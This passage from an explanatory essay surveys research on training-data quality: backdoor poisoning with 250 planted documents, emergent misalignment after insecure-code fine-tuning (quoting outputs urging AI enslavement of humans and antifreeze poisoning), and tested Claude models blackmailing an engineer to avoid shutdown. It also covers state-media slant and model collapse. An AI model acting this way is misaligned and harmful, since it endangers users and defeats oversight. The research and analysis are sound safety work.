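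The exact rate of unsafe output is uncertain. The filtered model's rate ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 percent across four classifiers, though with all four it was lower than the rate for the model trained on the original data. The team also trained five copies of each model and generated pictures five times from each copy. The filtered model averaged 17.7 percent and the original 21.8 percent, again about four points apart, but single results for the filtered model ranged from 11.4 to 20.1 percent. This spread is also doubtful, because the first row repeats the first column in both published grids of results, which looks like a copying error.

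The kind of unsafe image also matters. Weapons made up 37.5 percent of the flagged training images but accounted for only 0.8 of the four points, while nudity made up 27.9 percent and accounted for 1.8 points. A developer who can check only some categories would do better to start with nudity than with weapons, the largest category.

Later training can also undo much of the benefit of filtering. The team fine-tuned each model on about 3,350 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers had labelled safe. The unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent for the filtered model and from 20.6 to 26.6 percent for the unfiltered one, narrowing the gap between them from 4 points to 1.3. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the pictures more realistic, and therefore more recognisably unsafe. Greater realism could also help explain why, among 17 publicly available image generators,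 the newer ones tended to produce more unsafe pictures.

### When 250 documents are enough

A very different experiment, on language models, seems to give the opposite answer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

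A hundred planted documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, and the planted text made up 0.00016 percent of that. The smallest models trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text, so if the proportion had mattered, the largest should have needed many times more planted documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and with one planted during fine-tuning that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the number of planted examples predicted the attack's success much better than their share of the data did.

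This is worrying because anyone can publish 250 web pages, which is far easier than writing 1 percent of the internet. But 250 pages might not corrupt a leading commercial model. Those models have far more than 13 billion parameters and go through extensive post-training, and producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn. The German backdoor also slowly weakened when the team continued training on clean text.

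### Count or proportion?

Why would proportion matter for unsafe pictures and count for backdoors? Neither team tested this, so what follows is an inference. It starts from the fact that training rewards a model for matching frequencies within each context. If $n(c)$ is the number of times a context $c$ occurs in the data, and $n(c,x)$ the number of times $x$ follows it, the best probability for $x$ is

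$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{n(c,x)}{n(c)}.$$

Text that doesn't contain the context doesn't count toward either number. In the Canberra example, adding a million recipes to the dataset would leave the best probability for "Canberra" at 75 percent, but adding more correct sentences about the capital would raise it.

A backdoor trigger occurs only in the planted documents. If gibberish follows it in all 250 of them, the best estimate of the probability of gibberish after the trigger is 100 percent, whether the rest of the dataset holds six billion tokens or 260 billion. There only have to be enough planted documents for the model to learn the pattern. With unsafe pictures, however, the balance between safe and unsafe examples should affect the result, because a prompt for a woman on a beach resembles many harmless training images as well as some pornographic ones.

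Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Phrases that resembled the German trigger didn't set off the backdoor, which suggests that the model had learned to treat the trigger as a separate context. But training on clean text without the trigger weakened the backdoor, even though such text doesn't change the ratio. The formula gives the best possible fit, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every context, so learning one thing can partly erase another. A stronger test would be to plant a rare trigger and a common bad habit in the same dataset, then vary the amount of clean data.

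If the inference is right, a small amount of bad data is most dangerous on subjects that few other pages discuss, such as an obscure person, a new product or a local dispute that only state media cover.

### Insecure code and general malice

In the experiments so far, models learned roughly what the bad data showed them. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, found a case where they learned much more. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't requested and the assistant didn't mention.

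*Nature* published the study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) quotes some of the misaligned answers. The model said that AIs should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts, and it suggested muffins with antifreeze in them to a user who was fed up with her husband. Betley and colleagues called this behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

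The 20 percent figure comes from a selected group of questions, and on a larger group the rate was 5.9 percent. The effect also varied between models. Quanta Magazine reports that the smaller GPT-4o mini didn't show it unless the questions asked for code. But researchers at Imperial College London got malicious answers 40 percent of the time by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports.

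The most informative part of the study is a control, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The team kept the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the code was the same, its flaws alone can't have caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lay in what the answer implied about the assistant. A helpful assistant might write vulnerable code for a teacher, but it wouldn't slip the same code to somebody who had asked for a working program.

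A filter that looks only at the code would score both datasets the same, which makes data quality harder to judge. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The training answers contained nothing harmful, but the model still showed some emergent misalignment, while one trained on popular tastes did not.

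### Why would it spread?

One explanation is that the model had already learned to imitate villains. Pretraining data contain many kinds of characters, and a few thousand examples may be enough to make one of them more prominent. Researchers at OpenAI proposed a similar explanation in June 2025, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests it by changing a model's internal activity. The paper identifies a pattern that existed before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of bad data had in common. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no bad data raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent.

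The researchers could both prevent the behaviour and produce it, which is good evidence that the pattern plays a causal part. The same study found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples across more subjects increased misalignment. That makes sense if the model learns what the examples have in common. Bad code alone might mean only that the assistant is bad at code, but bad examples in code, medicine and finance together suggest a bad character.

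Other researchers are more doubtful. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the effect but finds it sensitive to small details of the data. A few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, most of this rapid improvement disappeared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and training methods, and its cause as still unsettled. The effect looks real, but any particular percentage depends heavily on the questions, the model and the formatting of the data.

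### Asking for the bad behaviour

If a request can give an innocent reason for bad code, as in the classroom control, a developer could add such a request to the training data on purpose. Two groups described this simple remedy, called inoculation prompting, in October 2025. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model.

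Tan and colleagues first tested the method on harmless habits, training a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Normally the model picked up both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code data, which removed almost all of the emergent misalignment, although the model continued to write insecure code.

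The likely reason is that training adjusts the model's score for each possible next token in proportion to $q(x) - p(x)$, the token's frequency in the data minus the probability the model gives it. If every example contains a flaw to which the model gives a 1 percent chance, the gap is 99 percentage points, and training changes the model a lot. If an instruction to be malicious has already raised that chance to 60 percent, the gap is only 40 points, so training does less to change how the assistant behaves without the instruction.

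Two findings support this account. Tan and colleagues tried a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention any flaw, and it didn't help. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings, including one where a model learns to write code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. They found that the instructions that best elicited the bad behaviour before training also best prevented the model from learning it.

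The protection is less complete than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues, some of whom discovered emergent misalignment, repeated the classroom experiment with GPT-4.1. The model again gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the team added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions, the rate rose to 7.1 percent, compared with only 0.3 percent for GPT-4o.

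They found the same problem when they diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of its fine-tuning data was insecure code. When they asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 percent for a model trained on 20 percent insecure code, and some misalignment remained at 5 percent insecure code. This fits the idea that models learn frequencies within contexts. The helpful conversations resemble the standard questions, so they would correct the model's behaviour there and leave it mostly unchanged where a prompt looks like code.

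A developer who mixes a little bad data with a lot of good data, then tests the model on everyday questions, could therefore miss the damage entirely. Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced the damage but left it in 0.41 percent of answers in the Python format. Inoculation can also create new triggers. In one test, the team used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to stop GPT-4.1 from learning to identify as Hitler. The model almost never identified as Hitler without an instruction, but in some training runs it did when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

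## Do models take on the slant of whoever wrote their data?

The bad data in the experiments so far was easy to recognise, consisting of pornography, gibberish and code with security holes. A great deal of other text is fluent and mostly accurate but written to make a government or company look good. A newspaper article drafted by a ministry has correct spelling, real dates and genuine quotations, so an ordinary quality filter is unlikely to remove it. Two studies from 2026 tested whether such text changes a model, one looking at news scripted by the Chinese state and the other at what people write about AI.

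### Scripted news in a web dataset

China's central government sometimes sends newspapers a scripted article and directs them to print it. Earlier research had traced 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 to these scripts. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined these with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought through officially approved content. They called the combined set state-coordinated media and searched for it in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a dataset of cleaned and deduplicated text from Common Crawl.

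Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. By this measure, 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64 percent) matched. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs to check the threshold. Among pairs just above it, one assistant thought 85.6 percent involved copying and the other thought 94.8 percent did.

The team's best-known comparison, that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, isn't quite fair because it counts official wording anywhere on the web but Wikipedia's wording only on Wikipedia's own site. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, they found matches in 0.13 percent of documents, so the better ratio is about 12. That is still large, since the two reference collections were of similar size.

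The official text is concentrated in documents about politics. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3.3 and 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate of 1.64 percent. Since unrelated pages have little effect on what a model learns about a subject, 24 percent may be a better guide than 1.64 percent for questions about Chinese politics.

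Only 12.2 percent of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading novels. Most of the matching pages share only a few passages with a state article. Waight and colleagues think more of the matches come from official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet than from websites reprinting whole articles.

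### Have commercial models read it?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the team looked for signs of memorisation. They picked the thousand 20-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated media and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. A completion counted if changing fewer than 40 percent of the characters would turn it into the real ending. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages.

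Both lists contain a lot of boilerplate. The official phrases include a pledge to follow Xi Jinping's thought, which a model completed, and the ordinary ones include a website's notice that articles express only their authors' views. A model could have learned the pledge from many different speeches, so completing it shows that the training data included official language, but not which pages it came from. The team therefore also tried three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely reprinted scripts, and the models could reproduce some of those too.

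### Adding scripted news to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team started with Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled papers, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages, using up to 64,000 more documents. They matched the unscripted articles to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They then gave every copy the same training in English to answer questions.

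GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama model that had not been trained on the Chinese documents. If the extra training made no difference, each copy would give the more favourable answer about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy gave the more favourable answer nearly 80 percent of the time.

All three kinds of text pushed the answers in the same direction, and scripted news pushed them furthest. When the team asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy. Because the two sets of news covered similar topics in the same years, the difference in their effects probably comes from how the scripts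 were written. The effect of ordinary web pages is harder to explain. People writing in Chinese may think better of China than people writing in English do, or those pages may already reflect decades of state control.

The effect also spread to other languages. It was strong in traditional Chinese characters and Japanese, and weaker in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese.

An anonymous referee for *Nature*, which published the study, objected that commercial models are trained on official text mixed with neutral and critical writing, whereas this small model's extra training used almost nothing but official text. The team replied that official text makes up a large share of Chinese pages on sensitive subjects, and that the model was trained to answer questions after it was trained on the news. But they agreed that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism, and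 they also point out that models tend to be influenced more by text used late in training, which is when Llama was trained on the scripts. The referee seems right about the size of the effect, because the 80 percent figure is very weak evidence of how far ChatGPT has shifted.

### The same question in two languages

If Chinese training text has made commercial models more favourable to the Chinese government, the effect should be strongest when people write to them in Chinese. The team put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, chose the one more favourable to its subject. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China, compared with 52.8 percent for other questions, which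 is about what guessing would give.

When an AI model judged the answers, the larger model from each company showed a bigger gap. The Chinese answer was more favourable 72.6 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, compared with 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Questions from real users gave similar results. In a sample of 98 real conversations about Chinese politics, 46 began with a request to write something, typically a school essay or a document for work.

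The last of the six studies covered 37 countries where at least 70 percent of the national language's speakers live. For each country, the team put about 134 questions to four models, in the national language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country and its leaders than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little or were slightly harsher in the national language. The pattern held for several other measures of media freedom. However, only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two lowest categories of the press-freedom index, so the result depends heavily on a few countries such as Vietnam, Türkiye and Turkmenistan.

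### Could something else explain it?

National pride may explain part of this, since people writing in Turkish may well be kinder about Türkiye than people writing in English. It can't be the whole explanation, because Danish and Finnish don't show the same effect. To test whether models are simply more polite in some languages, the team used the same languages to ask about the United States and China. They generally found no link between press freedom and how kind the answers were, although the languages of several less free countries did produce kinder answers about China.

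Other explanations are harder to rule out. Countries with an unfree press often differ from other countries in wealth and in how much text they put online. Companies may also do more of their post-training in English, which could make the English answers more critical regardless of what the pretraining data contained. Outsiders can't check this while companies keep their training methods secret.

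The comparison also measures which answer is more favourable, not which is more accurate. English-language writing about China has its own slants. The team suggests that the harsher answers in free countries may come partly from newspapers competing for readers who like bad news.

Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue, reasonably, that state control of the media best explains all six. The presence of official text in the training data and the gap between languages are both well established, but the link between them is inferred from experiments on small open models. The team repeated the Llama 2 experiment with Llama 3.1, but nobody outside the companies can run it on a commercial model. The commercial models in the main tests date from 2024 or earlier, though the team reports replicating the memorisation, two-language and 37-country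 results on the newest models available at publication.

The researchers believe the influence has so far been unintentional, unlike the deliberate poisoning described earlier. It also seems weaker than the effect of direct control. DeepSeek-R1, made by a company that the Chinese government regulates, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of the questions.

### What models read about AI

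Pretraining text also contains a lot of writing about AI, including novels about murderous computers, news stories about chatbots that went wrong, and research papers on how a future system might deceive its developers. Developers usually tell a chatbot that it is an AI assistant, so if the model has learned from this text that AIs scheme, it might scheme too. Researchers call this worry self-fulfilling misalignment.

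Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, at roughly $35,000 each. They trained the first on 550 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that discussed AI, including fictional AIs such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or that portrayed other non-human minds as evil. They replaced these documents, about 9 percent of the pretraining set, with other text. They trained the third and fourth on the unfiltered text plus invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AIs in these documents behaved badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's.

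The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each question offers two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The team wrote fictional documents about the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. They held back the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks, to see whether what the model learned would carry over to them.

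The table shows the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training. For the last two columns, the team told the model it was a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

| What the model read about AI | Base model | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Most AI writing removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
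| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |
| Good examples added only at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

Good examples helped far more than filtering did, and the benefit carried over to the held-out questions. Much of it remained after post-training on more than two million conversations, when the model given good examples still made misaligned choices less than a third as often as the model trained on ordinary text. A developer could get this benefit without restarting pretraining, because adding half a billion tokens of good examples at the very end worked about as well as spreading ten times as many throughout.

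The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. Adding them throughout raised the base model's rate from 45 to 51 percent on the main questions and made no real difference on the held-out ones. Each question has two options, so 51 percent is close to the 50 percent that random picking would produce. The late additions are better evidence because they resulted in a rate of 73.5 percent, well above chance.

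### Why did the bad examples help?

After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout did better than both the filtered model and the one trained on ordinary web text, which scored 33.5 percent against its 20.9 (lower is better). Tice and colleagues suggest that a model is easier to correct if it has learned early what misbehaviour looks like, as seems to happen with toxic text. It may also have helped that each invented document explained why the AI had rejected the other option, so even the bad examples included some account of the good one.

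Neither explanation is well established. The late bad examples contained the same kind of reasoning, yet they made the model worse. The improvement also began before post-training. The model's misaligned choices dropped sharply early in the last tenth of pretraining, although the share of bad examples hadn't changed. The team found no error in their setup that would explain this. They could train each version only once, so the reversal might not appear in a second run.

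### How much can multiple choice show?

Choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question is very different from deciding what to do with access to a company's email. A model could learn from the invented documents which answer sounds like a good AI without becoming any less likely to misbehave over a long task. The team chose this format because their models are too weak for realistic tests, and they say it measures inclinations rather than the ability to act on them.

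The good examples were also very close to the test. The team wrote an average of nearly 3,000 of them for each main question. The held-out questions are a fairer measure, but they come from the same question-writer and have the same format. When the team instead used general fiction, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, the models did much worse than with the targeted documents. The good examples also didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

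The paper's appendix also reports results for OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI that had none of the invented documents. Given the same "helpful, honest, and harmless" instruction, it made misaligned choices on 7.7 percent of the main questions. Models with the good examples also lost 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests of general ability. The experiment is good evidence that writing about AI affects how a model answers questions about AI, but it doesn't show that developers need special documents to get low misalignment scores.

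### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Anthropic has tried something similar on much larger models. In tests with fictional companies, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In an unfamiliar situation where it could act on its own, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

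The team therefore trained a model on invented documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories in which AIs act well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

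This doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good stories might help whatever the cause. The filtering experiment is a more direct test, though it removed research papers and news about AI along with the novels. The two teams also got different results from fiction. Kutasov and colleagues used larger models, mixed the stories with other documents, and tested what the models did rather than how they answered multiple-choice questions. Any of these could explain the different results.

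Their most useful result for judging data quality comes from conversations in which the assistant resists temptation. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that were very similar to the test and always showed the assistant behaving properly, but misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new replies in which the assistant was more likely to explain its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. A filter that checked only what the assistant did would have rated the two datasets the same.

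A third dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, lowered the rate to about 1 percent with 3 million tokens. The test-like examples needed about 85 million tokens to do as well. They also generalized less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on them, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike its training.

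These results come from a company testing its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't try.

### What a quality filter misses

Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million documents with official wording in CulturaX, even after its compilers had cleaned it. Removing duplicate pages usually leaves an official paragraph in place if the rest of the page is different. Dropping every known Chinese government and news site would still leave nearly nine tenths of the matching documents, and would also remove a good deal of unrelated text.

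Fact-checking can also miss slant that comes from omission. A report on a party meeting can give the correct date, speakers and vote but leave out the people the police kept away. A model trained on thousands of such reports will learn to describe meetings in the same way.

Censorship is even harder to correct, because it removes text. Suppose there are 100 web pages about an official, 60 favourable and 40 critical. A government that wants to reduce the critical share to 25 percent can publish 60 more favourable pages, leaving 40 critical pages out of 160, or delete 20 critical pages, leaving 20 out of 80. A model trained to match frequencies would learn the same balance from either set. A developer who recognised the 60 added pages could remove them and return the critical share to 40 percent, but could not recover the deleted pages or tell from the remaining text that they were missing.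 The match rates in CulturaX therefore measure only the part of the state's influence that comes from adding text.

Money makes the imbalance worse, because state media can afford to give their articles away, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block AI companies' crawlers. Institutions other than governments also have this kind of influence. Waight and colleagues also asked models about national vaccination schedules, and the results suggest that public health bodies shape the answers in their own languages.

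Developers can't filter for what is missing, but they could add text to balance what is there, as both AI-conduct studies did with some success. However, whoever writes the added text has a purpose too. Anthropic produced its documents about Claude's constitution in bulk to change what a model says and does, though it is open about this and most people would agree that an AI shouldn't blackmail anyone. Tice and colleagues note that people with bad values could use the same technique. A developer who tried to write balanced documents about Chinese politics would find much less agreement on what to write.

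## What happens when the training data were written by other models?

Some developers deliberately train on text that other models wrote, and many more do so because the web is filling up with it. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages and corrected the results for the detectors' errors. They estimated that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. It is 11.6 percent on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5 percent on the least linked, which mostly belong to small businesses, local groups and individuals. A page counts even if a person wrote it and a chatbot only tidied the English, so the share of machine-written words is probably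 lower.

### How rare cases disappear

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model is trained on the previous model's output. They call the result model collapse. At first the models lose rare material. Later their output varies much less and bears little resemblance to the original data.

The main cause is chance. Suppose a word occurs once in a large dataset, and a model that has learned every frequency perfectly writes a new dataset of the same size. The word should appear once on average, but 37 percent of the time it won't appear at all. The next model then gives it a probability of zero, and it can't come back. Repeating the calculation gives these chances that a word survives:

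| Occurrences in the original data | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred. Real models also introduce errors because they can't represent the data exactly and their training is imperfect.

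Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every passage to make an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for nine generations. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on real articles scored 34. When later models were trained without any of the original articles, they scored 20 to 28 points worse, and the ninth continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Keeping a random tenth of the original articles in the training data prevented most of the decline.

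The team generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. This favours common phrases from the start, so the experiment probably exaggerates how fast unusual text would disappear under ordinary sampling.

### A worked example

The same thing happens to a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Suppose people's heights have an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, which makes the variance 100. In each generation, we fit a bell curve to $N$ heights, draw $N$ new heights from that curve and discard the old ones.

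Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the curve that makes the measurements most probable. Its average is the sample average $\bar x$, and its variance is the mean squared distance from $\bar x$. That variance tends to be too small, because $\bar x$ lies closer to the sample than the true average $\mu$ does:

$$\frac1N\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2=\frac1N\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2-(\bar x-\mu)^2.$$

On average, the first term on the right is the true variance $\sigma^2$ and the second is $\sigma^2/N$. The expected variance of the fitted curve is therefore $\frac{N-1}{N}\sigma^2$. Every generation loses the same fraction again, so after $n$ generations $\left(\frac{N-1}{N}\right)^n$ of the original variance is left:

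| People per generation | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

With 100 people and 100 generations, the expected variance falls from 100 to 36.6, which is a standard deviation of about 6 cm. If the average stayed at 170 cm, the share of people taller than 195 cm would drop from about one in 160 to one in 55,000. But the average also drifts, typically by about 8 cm, so a run usually ends with heights clustered closely around the wrong average.

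Dividing by $N-1$ instead of $N$ corrects the bias. Shumailov and colleagues use this correction in their theorem, and the variance still goes to zero. To see why, suppose each generation either raises the variance by half or cuts it by half, with equal chances. The average change is zero, but one rise and one cut leave $1.5\times0.5$, or 75 percent, of the original variance. A few runs with enormous variance keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink. Suresh and colleagues found that the spread vanishes after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each, so this would take a very long time for a dataset of a trillion words.

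### Keeping the original data

The heights example throws away the old measurements every time, but the web's existing text is still there after a model is trained. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data with adding to them. The team trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed as good or improved when the team kept everything and added the new stories.

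The larger dataset was only part of the reason. In another test, the team replaced the stories each time but generated enough new ones to match the size of the growing collection. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

The paper also gives an exact result for linear regression, which predicts a number from $d$ inputs. The first model learns from $T$ real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. After $n$ rounds the expected squared error is

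$$\text{replacing: }\ \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n \qquad\qquad \text{adding: }\ \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

The formula for replacing the data comes from earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. If the data accumulate, the answers from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the dataset when they are added. Their noise is diluted by that factor, which becomes $1/i^2$ when squared. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times that of the first model if the data are replaced and 1.63 times if they accumulate. With accumulation, it stays below 1.65 times however many rounds follow.

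A model's error can increase even when it is bounded. Image models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on photographs of faces continued to worsen slowly even when all the data were kept, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses. The theory predicts that uncommon features like these would disappear first.

In practice, people also keep writing new text, and developers can't reliably tell it from machine-written text. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that, for bell curves, estimates still approach the truth if any fixed share of each new batch is real, even without labels showing which data are real. However, learning slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic (made by a model). The web's 24 percent is below half, but it counts all the pages in a crawl, including old ones, and the share among new pages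 is probably higher.

### What counts as collapse?

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because they counted any worsening. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same graph showed no collapse, because they counted only error that grows without limit.

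Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic failure as long as real data accumulate alongside synthetic data. They do expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much. Their view fits the evidence well, but it isn't independent, since two of the four authors also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper. They calculate that, in a simple mathematical model, developers could train trillions of models before only one possible output remained. Total collapse is therefore less of a worry than losing a village or an illness that only one page mentions. If nobody keeps the original data, a word that occurs once has a 16 percent chance of lasting ten rounds.

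### Using synthetic data on purpose

Developers have found that model-written text can be good training data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of natural and synthetic text. Some of the synthetic text was web pages that a model had rewritten in clearer English or as questions and answers, and the rest was textbook chapters that a model had written from scratch.

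With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than web text alone. On their own, rewritten pages were no better than web text, and generated textbooks were clearly worse. Making textbooks a third of the mixture eventually helped, but making them two thirds did harm. This is probably because a rewritten page keeps the content a person put there, while the model generated each textbook from only a few keywords or an outline.

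The speed-up is impressive but somewhat inflated, because Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text. Rewriting a messy page also cleans it, so a developer who already filters carefully should expect a smaller gain. Kang and colleagues also tested only one round of training on synthetic data, so their results can't show what happens over several generations.

Rewriting doesn't seem to add test answers to the data, which is another common worry. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that 735 documents per billion tokens overlapped with test questions after rewriting, compared with 841 in the source text.

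### A fondness for owls

In all these cases, someone could in principle see the damage by comparing the synthetic data with the original. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case, which they called subliminal learning, where the data look completely harmless. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls, then gave it short lists of three-digit numbers to continue. They filtered out every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, which was 23 to 38 percent of replies according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about owls.

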